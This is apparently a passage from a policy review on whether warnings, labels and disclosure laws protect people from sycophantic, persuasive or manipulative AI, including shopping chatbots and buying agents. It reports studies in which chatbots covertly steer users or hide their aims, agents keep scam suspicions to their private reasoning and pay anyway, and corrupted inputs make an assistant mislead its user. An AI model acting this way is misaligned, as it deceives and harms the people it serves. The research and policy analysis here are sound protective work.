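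The contrast between trust and influence is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The harm warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and users' sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The contrast is better supported for making amends, where the harm warning's estimated effect was close to zero.

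The experiment had no group with a non-flattering chatbot, so it can't be used to measure how much of flattery's effect a label removed. Results from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Judging by their published intervals, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by about 0.64 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 0.26. On that basis, the two warnings removed about an eighth to a seventh of the effect on feeling in the right, and at most about 30%. A reduction of half, like the one for political persuasion, would have been 0.32 standard deviations, well outside the intervals for both warnings.

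The range is much wider for making amends. The flattery warning may have removed between none and about two-thirds of the effect, and the harm warning at most about a third.

This comparison probably understates how well the labels work, because the other chatbot in the earlier experiment disapproved of users instead of staying neutral. If a neutral chatbot's effect would have been halfway between those of the flattering and disapproving chatbots, then flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by 0.32. The labels would have removed about a quarter of that increase, and it is just possible that they removed half. Labels probably remove only a small part of flattery's effect, but this evidence doesn't establish that they remove none.

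### Distrusting a chatbot and still following it

The labels may have done little partly because they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Among the readers who judged a reply from a supposed person or AI, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had more influence on those who thought the adviser was objective. A label that made a chatbot seem much less objective might therefore weaken its influence. But these readers formed their own views of the adviser, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

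People can also distrust a speaker and still find an argument convincing. A voter who knows that a chatbot is campaigning for a policy may still learn a relevant fact from it. That could be one reason the chatbot in the British experiment moved people by 6.3 points even after revealing its goal and instructions. Some of that influence may be reasonable, but not all of it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their persuasive instructions from an earlier study, in which 62% of one model's claims were accurate under such instructions, compared with 78% under other instructions.

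Flattery may depend even less on trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research by Chan and Sengupta (2010) in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. A customer who knows that a shop assistant compliments everyone may still like a coat more after being complimented on it.

### Why a warning might work against argument but not flattery

The most obvious difference between the experiments is that one chatbot opposed the user and the other agreed. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A warning of bias therefore confirms what people already suspect of a chatbot that opposes them, but contradicts their impression of one that flatters them.

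People who agree with a message also do less to resist it. In the British experiment, people who fully supported the policy beforehand scored about 1.1 points lower on a seven-point measure of arguing back than people who were neutral. Revealing the chatbot's intent raised scores by only about 0.6 points, so a warned supporter would argue back less than an unwarned neutral person.

That experiment could provide a better test, because its chatbot promoted the same policy to supporters and opponents. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that people's initial views changed the disclosure's effect on anger or on arguing back, but they did not report the same test for attitudes. If the disclosure protected opponents of a policy but not its supporters, that would be good evidence that agreement makes flattery hard to resist.

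But agreement does not always make AI more persuasive. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) cites one study in which AI was more persuasive when it shared the user's values and sometimes backfired when it did not. In another, people were more vulnerable to deceptive rhetoric when the message contradicted their beliefs. A chatbot can also sound agreeable while arguing for something the user opposes.

A second possible explanation is that the conversations had different subjects. Political persuasion concerns the world, while the flattering chatbot told people that they had behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this makes flattery harder to discount than misinformation. People like to believe they were right in a quarrel, and few have as much personal stake in zoning rules. But the researchers also cite a study by Marvel and Ju (2026), in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence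 that flattering AI caused in political discussions. If that result holds up, the AI's agreement with the user matters more than whether the subject is personal.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose that flattery works by making people feel understood. A label is meant to make users think about the chatbot's reliability, which may not change that feeling. None of their banners detectably changed how much users felt understood, validated or cared for. This fits the explanation but does not show that these feelings made anyone refuse to apologise.

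The experiments that PsyPost describes suggest a different cause. The researchers tested two parts of flattery separately and found that a one-sided choice of facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. Validation may matter more in a quarrel with a friend, which is more emotional than an ordinary discussion of facts. But the flattering replies about quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied were also one-sided, as they were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

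This may explain the different results. Someone who favours a higher minimum wage already knows some arguments for it, so once a warning puts her on guard against a chatbot arguing the opposite, she can answer it. When she consults a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the arguments she lacks are the friend's. She can learn from a label that the chatbot agrees too readily, but not how the friend felt or what the friend remembers. She might learn more by asking the chatbot to make the friend's case, or by asking the friend.

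The experiments also differed in how the warnings were worded and displayed. The political notices described an intention to persuade, whereas the flattery banners described a tendency that "may" occur. The British participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a card before they could begin, while users could ignore the flattery banner as they typed. A more forceful notice about flattery might work.

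One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenged users' views. Researchers could give the same warning to some users of each of the three AIs, on both personal and political subjects, and compare their decisions with those of unwarned users.

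### Exposing tactics during the conversation

A warning at the start leaves the user to spot each attempt at manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that points out these attempts as they happen. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, and it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as taking large financial risks. The chatbot could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

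People with the ordinary chat window saw only the conversation. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the suspect phrase, named the tactic and showed its possible aim. A summary styled like a nutrition label counted the tactics and described what a healthier assistant would have done.

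People who saw these displays moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than people who did not. They also thought the chatbot was less ethical and reliable, and its advice more biased. The result suggests that a warning can protect people from a chatbot that uses flattery, at least when the flattery serves a hidden goal and is only one of several tactics.

The 78% figure shows what a nearly perfect detector might achieve. At every turn, the chatbot chose its tactic before writing its reply, and the display took its information from that plan. Nobody outside the study would have such access to a manipulator's intentions. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored 0.01 to 0.11 against the researchers, barely better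 than chance. A display that relied on the classifier would tag many harmless replies and miss many manipulative ones.

The chatbot was also instructed to back off when a user resisted, which a determined manipulator would not do. Every participant faced a harmful chatbot, so the results cannot show whether the display would let people accept good advice from an honest one.

Interviews with 12 people who tried an early version suggest that such a display should be brief. They liked the short tags but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, because it contained too much information. One person said the tags explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", which a general warning cannot do. But participants were less interested in the display when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

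### Training people before the conversation

People can be trained without access to the other side's plans. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, imitates sample answers and learns to choose the replies that earn the highest reward. Along the way, players see examples of manipulation and produce persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

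Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped to book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" options. Players of the game had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot. If half of a group would normally comply, this would reduce the share to about 37%. The 95% interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true benefit could be negligible.

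No real money changed hands, although the researchers asked people to act as if it did. The game reduced compliance with both the charity's request and the suspicious one, which looks like general suspicion. Fan and colleagues also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players of the game gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). But the game may have changed who agreed to pay, which could affect these averages.

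In the hotel task, people who had played the game thought the booking chatbot was more truthful and more persuasive than the control group did, but they were less likely to choose a hotel it was promoting.

It isn't clear why the game worked. It raised people's AI literacy scores, but those scores did not predict who resisted, and trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The examples of manipulation may have inoculated people against it, or people may have been more alert after an interactive task than after a video. A comparison with an equally interactive game on another subject would help distinguish between these explanations.

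### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but the limited evidence on such warnings is not encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that these notices share the weaknesses of labels about flattery. They also cite a study by Puppart and Aru (2025) that, according to its title, found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

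Mistakes are harder to allow for than persuasion. People who know that a chatbot is promoting a policy can discount everything it says in favour of that policy. But mistakes do not all lean the same way, so people who know only that the chatbot makes them cannot tell which way to correct.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get 70 right. If a warning makes her ignore the chatbot, she gets 20 more questions wrong than if she had accepted all its answers. She would do better to check some of them, but if she has time for only 20 and picks them at random, she will find about two of the ten mistakes. If the chatbot marked its 20 least certain answers, and eight of the mistakes were among them, she could find all eight by checking those 20 instead.

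## Can people protect themselves when AI agents sell to them or bargain for them?

People can do little at present to protect themselves from an AI that sells to them or bargains for them, mainly because they seldom notice when it leaves them worse off. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can often look it up, but a second-hand bicycle has no single correct price. The most encouraging evidence comes from warning AI agents instead of people. Adding a one-sentence warning to their instructions made several agents much less likely to fall for a scam website.

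Industry figures cited by Salvi and colleagues suggest that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. An AI-assisted purchase doesn't have to involve an agent that pays, so probably fewer people used one.

### Buying a book from a chatbot with favourites

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models and suggested five books at a time.

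One version of the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described all five books neutrally. The other three were told to persuade people to pick sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was told to hide what it was doing.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the $1.

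| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Change after the reveal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
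| Persuading chatbot, hiding its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who picked a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The five models did not differ detectably in how well they persuaded.

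The warning's effect is uncertain. The warned group chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the unwarned group, and the 95% interval, widened to allow for the number of comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. Persuasion had added 34.4 points, so the best estimate is that the warning removed about a sixth of that effect, and it could have removed up to about 44%. The warning may therefore have helped, but a reduction of half, like the one in the political experiments, looks unlikely. The two groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026, so a difference between the volunteers could have hidden or exaggerated the warning's effect.

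The label may have done little because so much of the persuasion lay in how the chatbot described the other books. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It described the others flatly or with caveats, and the more it did this, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book. The chatbot picked its own tactics in each conversation, so this pattern does not prove that playing down the alternatives caused the choice. If it did, the label was in the wrong place, because a shopper who discounts the praise for the sponsored book still has a poor impression of the other four.

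The shoppers also had less knowledge to help them resist persuasion than people discussing politics, because a shopper depends on the chatbot for nearly all information about an unfamiliar novel. Sometimes the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as a patient may take a doctor's admission of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise.

Most people who missed the steering did not notice anything. When people reported bias from the openly persuasive chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Only 39.9% of the warned group reported any bias, although the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote some books. Some of the rest may have noticed the promotion but not thought of it as "bias", the word used in the question.

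Telling the chatbot to hide its aim lowered the share of sponsored choices by 20.5 points, more than three times the estimated effect of warning the shopper. The discreet chatbot had to describe all the books at similar length, and it criticized the alternatives less. It still got shoppers to choose sponsored books much more often than the neutral chatbot did, and fewer people noticed it than noticed the open version.

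### Did the shoppers lose anything?

Choosing a sponsored book was not in itself a loss, because the software picked sponsored books at random and they were as likely as any others to suit the reader. All five groups were about equally confident that their book was a good fit. The experiment therefore shows strong influence but not exploitation. A real shop would have reason to promote whatever earned it the most, and its customers could then pay more or get something worse.

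Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot created genuine conviction, since people it had persuaded kept their books at least as often as others did. That reading is generous, because more than 60% of people in every group gave up their book for a dollar, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. Most of them evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, so they were easy to steer.

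After the reveal, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and the small fall in the search group could be chance. The warned group reacted as strongly as the other two, even though it should have had the least to learn from the reveal. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned more from the full explanation, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation, than from the labels.

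A single choice of a cheap book is weak evidence of how people would buy a laptop or a pension. They might take more care over an expensive purchase. Repeated dealings could make them more sceptical of the chatbot or more attached to it.

### When agents bargain on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard that he already owned. The employees then met to exchange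 the goods.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which was real. In two copies, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because all four copies had the same goods for sale, Anthropic could compare the prices an item sold for with different agents.

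The stronger model, Opus, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the weaker model, Haiku, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. People with the stronger agent also completed about two more deals. Some price gaps were much larger. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may overstate the stronger model's advantage if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

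A person who made five deals through the weaker agent would have lost about $13 in total, but only $2 or $3 at a time. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. The similar ratings are understandable, since a price can be fair even if another agent would have got one $2.50 better.

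Participants also ranked their overall results from each copy of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. Anthropic presents this as further evidence that people did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence is weak because the sample is so small. These numbers are consistent with a true preference rate for the stronger agent's results anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%.

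Nobody told the participants in Project Deal which model they had, so the project shows that people can lose without noticing, but not whether a warning would have helped. There is some reason to doubt that a simple warning would. Someone who learns that their agent is weak might tell it to bargain harder. Some participants gave such instructions without being warned, and Anthropic found no significant effect on whether their goods sold or on what they paid as buyers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

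A list of what similar goods had sold for would probably have been more useful than a warning. Anthropic could see the losses only because it had run the same market four times, but an ordinary customer sees only the price from a single negotiation.

The setting was also unusually gentle. The traders were colleagues exchanging cheap goods with the company's money, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. A company that bargains with thousands of customers would have good reason to use the strongest agent it could get.

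### Sending an agent of one's own

An AI agent acting for a consumer could remove several of the weaknesses that make warnings fail. It can read a long contract in seconds and refuse a salesperson without embarrassment. But websites can manipulate agents too, and in one large test they did so more often than they manipulated people.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2026) gave agents 700 tasks on websites containing dark patterns, the kind of manipulative design that drivers met on their cars' consent screens. They generated 600 of the tasks and built the other 100 from saved copies of real websites. An agent might have to buy a bouquet on a page where expensive delivery was already selected. It was always possible to complete the user's task and avoid the trick.

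On the generated sites, the tricks worked on the six agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. The gap was similar on the real sites. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the tricks from the generated sites, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks, so the agents were able to do the shopping.

The gap between people and agents depended on the trick. Claims about what other customers were doing, such as a notice that many people are viewing an item, steered people 18% of the time and most agents about 90% of the time. The gap was smaller for tricks that slipped an extra cost into the order, which caught people 55% of the time and agents 50% to 86%. Many people seem to have learned to ignore claims about popularity, while an agent may treat them as information about the product.

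More capable agents did worse in some comparisons. In one family of models, the tricks worked about 40% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the success rate rose from about 38% to 71% as the researchers let the model reason more before acting. In one task, a pop-up promoted a particular air fryer as "Soon Gone Forever". The model dismissed this as marketing and bought a different one when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up and later decided that the promotion might be a sign of a good product.

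Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable. Part of this pattern may arise because weaker agents often get stuck before they reach the trick. When Gemini had the least room to reason, at least 45% of its attempts ended with the agent neither completing the task nor triggering the trick. With the most reasoning, almost none ended that way. The tricks also worked slightly less often on GPT-5 (71%) than on the older GPT-4o (79%), which is the opposite of what the conclusion would predict. These tests give no reason to expect a more capable agent to be safe, but they do not establish that its capability makes it unsafe.

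### Agents that suspect a scam and pay anyway

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on six newer models on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The agents received ordinary requests, such as booking a flat, and started on the relevant site. Depending on the model, the scams deceived the agents in 11% to 35% of attempts, and the agents completed 94% to 100% of the legitimate tasks.

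In 45% of the attempts where a scam succeeded, the agent had already mentioned a specific risk on the site. One agent noted that a website required a 200-rouble payment to release a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid. An earlier benchmark by Roy and colleagues (2026), *"I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam"*, describes a similar failure with personal information and calls it "detection without defense".

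The agents in the newer test went ahead with only 2% of the scams that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 28% of those that asked for a payment. This may not contradict the earlier benchmark, because personal information also includes details such as a home address, which an honest shop needs too.

The agents could usually recognize scams well enough to protect their users. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a website was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the ones that had deceived them, and rarely called a legitimate site a scam. Similarly, people can pass a fraud quiz and then fall for a fraudulent phone call.

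Agents that raised a concern but went ahead nearly always cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. Asking an agent to rent a flat for up to $500 does not authorize it to send a deposit to a stranger, but several agents acted as though it did.

The user may not find out in time to object. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at 220 attempts in which an agent was deceived. In 164 of them, the agent expressed its concern in its private reasoning but not in its messages. After the main warning sign appeared, a deceived agent typically took only two more actions before it paid or handed over the details.

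### Warning the agent instead of the person

A warning worked far better on these agents than most warnings have worked on people. For three of the models, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that a site might be fraudulent and telling the agent to check before paying or giving out details. The scams' success rate fell from about 25% to about 1%, while the agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks fell by only three percentage points.

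These agents became better at telling scams from honest offers, whereas many warnings make people more suspicious of both. The imaginary person in the earlier example lost 99 honest offers for every scam avoided. With the same mix of offers, these agents would lose about 12. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 53 legitimate sites. The user could still complete many of the lost purchases in person.

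Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, so a belief that the money was imaginary probably doesn't explain why they paid. The sentence that worked may have done so by changing the user's request. An agent told to buy something can treat a strange fee as one more step, but an agent told to check first has to do so before it can finish the job.

Warnings did much less in the experiments on dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of the tricks and told them to avoid them, but this cut the tricks' success rate by an average of only 12%. Having a second AI model examine each page and point out the suspicious element cut it by 28.6%. These experiments used older models, which may explain some of the difference. But an agent can also walk away from a scam, whereas it has to use a manipulative website to finish its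 task and must find the trick on the way. Similarly, a person can hang up on a fraudulent caller but has to deal with a skilled car dealer to buy a car from one.

The scam websites were also easier to resist than real fraudsters. Wu and colleagues made sure each site showed a clear warning sign before the agent paid, adding the sign themselves on about half of the sites. None of the sites could argue back. The study did not test people, so it cannot show whether a warned agent is safer than its owner would have been.

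### Watching over a compromised assistant

Users may still need to check their own agent's work, because an outsider can make an agent mislead its user by corrupting the material it reads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people would notice. Each of their 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a journey, with an assistant that the researchers had compromised, and then said whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable.

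Each participant saw one of three warnings. Something seemed wrong to 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start, 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% of those who saw an alert that interrupted their work and required a response. The share who correctly described the problem rose from 2.7% with the single notice to 17.2% with the alert.

These figures are probably averages per task. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but they also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. They also report the group sizes inconsistently, so the small gap between the reminder and the alert may depend on only a few people. Both worked better than the opening notice by a larger margin, which is easier to explain because only 24% of the people who got that notice remembered seeing it.

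People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI noticed them about as rarely as people who did not feel sure (8.0% and 8.9%). Participants rated an error in a medical report as the most serious of the nine possible problems, yet only 7.3% of those given that task noticed it. Professionals with technical expertise did slightly worse than other people.

The stronger warnings often increased trust in AI agents among people who saw them and still missed the deception. One person said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Some employees reacted to phishing training the same way.

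Every task contained a deception, so the experiment cannot show how often the warnings would make people doubt an honest assistant. It also counted anyone who was "unsure" as having noticed, though someone who is unsure may still accept the result. In ordinary use, an interrupting alert would need a reliable way to detect suspicious output, or people would soon dismiss it out of habit.

The alert helped most where people could check the work easily. The share who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% when the assistant was writing a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% when it was searching the web, but only from 7.9% to 15% when it was comparing travel options. People can spot a bad cover letter by reading it, but a traveller who suspects an inflated fare has to repeat the price search that the assistant was supposed to do for them.

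## What should labels, disclosure rules and other protections for AI users do?

A label should tell AI users something new that they can act on. Where users cannot see a harm or have no way to avoid it, a rule should make the AI company, or a bank or other firm that can stop the harm, responsible for preventing it. Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on notices that a chatbot is AI. Most users already know this, and in experiments such notices had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence.

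### What the current rules disclose

Disclosure rules for AI have taken effect in New York, California and the European Union since November 2025.

| Rule | In effect since | What users learn | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | They are not communicating with a human | Identity |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | 10 November 2025 | An algorithm used their personal data to set a price | Tactic |
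| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A companion chatbot is not human, and such chatbots may not suit some minors | Identity and general risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | They are dealing with an AI system | Identity |

None of these rules requires a company to disclose what its AI is trying to get the user to do, even though notices about intentions are the kind that cut political persuasion by about half.

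The EU rule applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. They must design the system so that people know by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

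The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the date for this duty unchanged. The amendment gave providers of older generative systems until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on their output, an extension that has just run out. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a further duty to make watermark detection work across systems starts on 2 February 2027. These marks help software recognise AI content, but someone chatting with a bot cannot see them, so they do not replace the notice.

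Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that negotiates or makes purchases should disclose not only that it is AI but also whom it is acting for. This comes closer to revealing a motive, and a buyer who learns that a helpful agent works for the seller has a reason to discount its advice. Still, it would have added little for the people who chose ebooks with Salvi and colleagues' chatbot. Customers presumably assume that a shop's chatbot works for the shop, but they do not know which books it has instructions to push.

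The Commission hopes that identity notices will help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. The label experiments give little support for this in ordinary chats, but they did not test whether notices prevent impersonation, which is another of the Commission's aims. Someone who hears a human-sounding voice on the phone may learn something important from being told it is a machine, although criminals will ignore the rule. Article 50 also requires labels on deepfakes, and the evidence for those is better, since specific warnings have removed much of a deepfake's effect.

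The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it does not cover a shop's sales chatbot, however persuasive. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must always give this notice to users they know to be minors, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening might therefore never see a reminder. Operators must also have a protocol to stop their chatbots producing content about suicide or self-harm, a protection that does not depend on the user's attention.

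New York's companion law requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours during a long one, for adults as well as children. The label experiments come close to testing the opening notice. They provide much less evidence about the reminders, because each participant had a single short conversation. A reminder to take a break might help someone who talks to a companion for hours. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a New York bill, S9051B, that would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

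The pricing law requires a different kind of notice, which reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A shopper who sees it next to a $24 price learns how the price was set, but not whether other people are paying $20 or $28. The label experiments measured opinions, judgements about quarrels and choices of books, so they are weak evidence of how shoppers would respond. The payday loan envelope suggests that a dollar comparison, such as "The average customer paid $20 this week", would be more useful. UK regulators went further. Since 2022 they have banned home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones, which protects customers who never compare prices.

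### Making banks pay for fraud

In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending them money by bank transfer. More than 180,000 people in the UK lose around £0.5 billion a year to it, or about £2,800 each, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report by the consultancy Axiom Economics.

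Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this fraud for transfers within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. According to the regulator's early figures, victims got back about 86% of the money covered by the rule in its first three months.

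A refund helps people who noticed nothing wrong. It also gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers will each lose £2,800 unless it spends £1 million on better detection. The bank saves £1 million by doing nothing if customers bear the losses, but doing nothing costs it £1.4 million if it must refund half. Making the receiving bank pay the other half matters too, because that bank holds the criminal's account and can close it.

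The 86% figure shows who bore the losses but not whether there were fewer of them. A criminal who gets away with the money keeps it no matter who bears the loss. A fall in fraud after October 2024 would not prove that the rule worked, because banks were changing their defences and criminals were changing their methods at the same time. When Axiom's report came out, the regulator had committed to an independently led evaluation.

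Critics of reimbursement worry that people who expect a refund will be less careful. The £100 deduction does little to discourage carelessness, since it is under 4% of the average loss. But most victims of impersonation scams don't know they are taking a risk, so the prospect of a refund can hardly have made them less careful. The worry is more plausible for purchases, where somebody might risk buying a suspiciously cheap laptop. Banks may also pass the cost on to honest customers. Passing on the whole £0.5 billion would cost each UK adult about £9 a year.

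### Slowing or blocking risky payments

Banks that have to pay for fraud will want to warn customers about it, but if every payment carries a warning, people soon dismiss it without reading it. Axiom's report suggests that banks could show warnings only on payments that look risky.

If 100 of a million payments are scams, a warning on every payment is right once in 10,000 times. A detector that caught 60 of the scams and wrongly flagged one honest payment in 1,000 would produce about 1,060 warnings, of which about one in 18 would be right. A customer who rarely saw a warning, and knew it was right that often, would have a good reason to stop and check. But the other 40 victims would get no warning, and some might take its absence as a sign that the payment was safe.

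Even a well-targeted warning may come too late. Someone buying a non-existent car on an online marketplace has usually decided to buy it before opening the banking app, so the report also considers warnings at the point of purchase, which only the marketplace can show. The report notes that relatively little research has tested whether measures against fraud work in practice.

A bank can also hold the payment. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the customer time to calm down or speak to a relative, and the bank time to investigate.

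Delays also hold up honest payments. If the imaginary detector triggered a delay, and half of the 60 people it caught then changed their minds, they would save £84,000 in total. About 1,000 honest customers would have to wait, so the policy would be worthwhile if each delay cost them less than £84 on average. Delaying payment for a sofa could plausibly cost less than that, but a house buyer could lose the house. The bank could limit such losses by releasing a payment early once it had confirmed the details with the recipient through a number it already held.

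Some victims still insist on paying after every delay and explanation. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict the account of anyone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer. An order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and borrowing for up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. They may issue an order only as a last resort, and the person can still ask for money to live on.

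Mr Lee, the retired engineer whom neither his bank president nor his FBI contact could persuade, is the kind of person this power could help. He sent an average of about $90,000 a week, so a single 30-day order might have kept nearly $400,000 from the scammer, at least for a while. But an order does not change what the victim believes. If he still trusts the scammer, he may raise the money elsewhere while the order is in force, or pay once it ends. The number of orders police issue is therefore a poor measure of success. A better one would be how much money the people concerned still have a year later.

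Such an order is also the most intrusive of these measures. The police may be wrong about a romance or an investment, and adults are normally free to waste their savings. The order is easiest to justify when the evidence of fraud is specific, the payment is irreversible and the restriction is brief. An independent appeal would also help, because the person under the order will usually think the police have made a mistake.

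### Logins that fake websites cannot steal

Phishing-resistant login protects people even when a fake website fools them completely. A passkey or security key replaces the password with a secret that never leaves the user's device. At sign-in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device answers with a digital signature that is valid only for the web address where the user registered. A fake site has a different address, so it gets nothing it can use to log in as the user.

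Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account successfully phished since early 2017, when it began to require security keys. The company had no control group, and it counted stolen accounts rather than clicks, the measure used for phishing training at UC San Diego Health. Even so, Google's result looks far better than the small effect of that training.

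Security keys cost money, and people lose them, so a service needs a way to let locked-out users back in. Criminals can attack that procedure instead. The keys also protect only the login. A customer can sign in securely and then send her savings to a scammer, so banks need the payment controls as well.

### Controls on what an agent can spend

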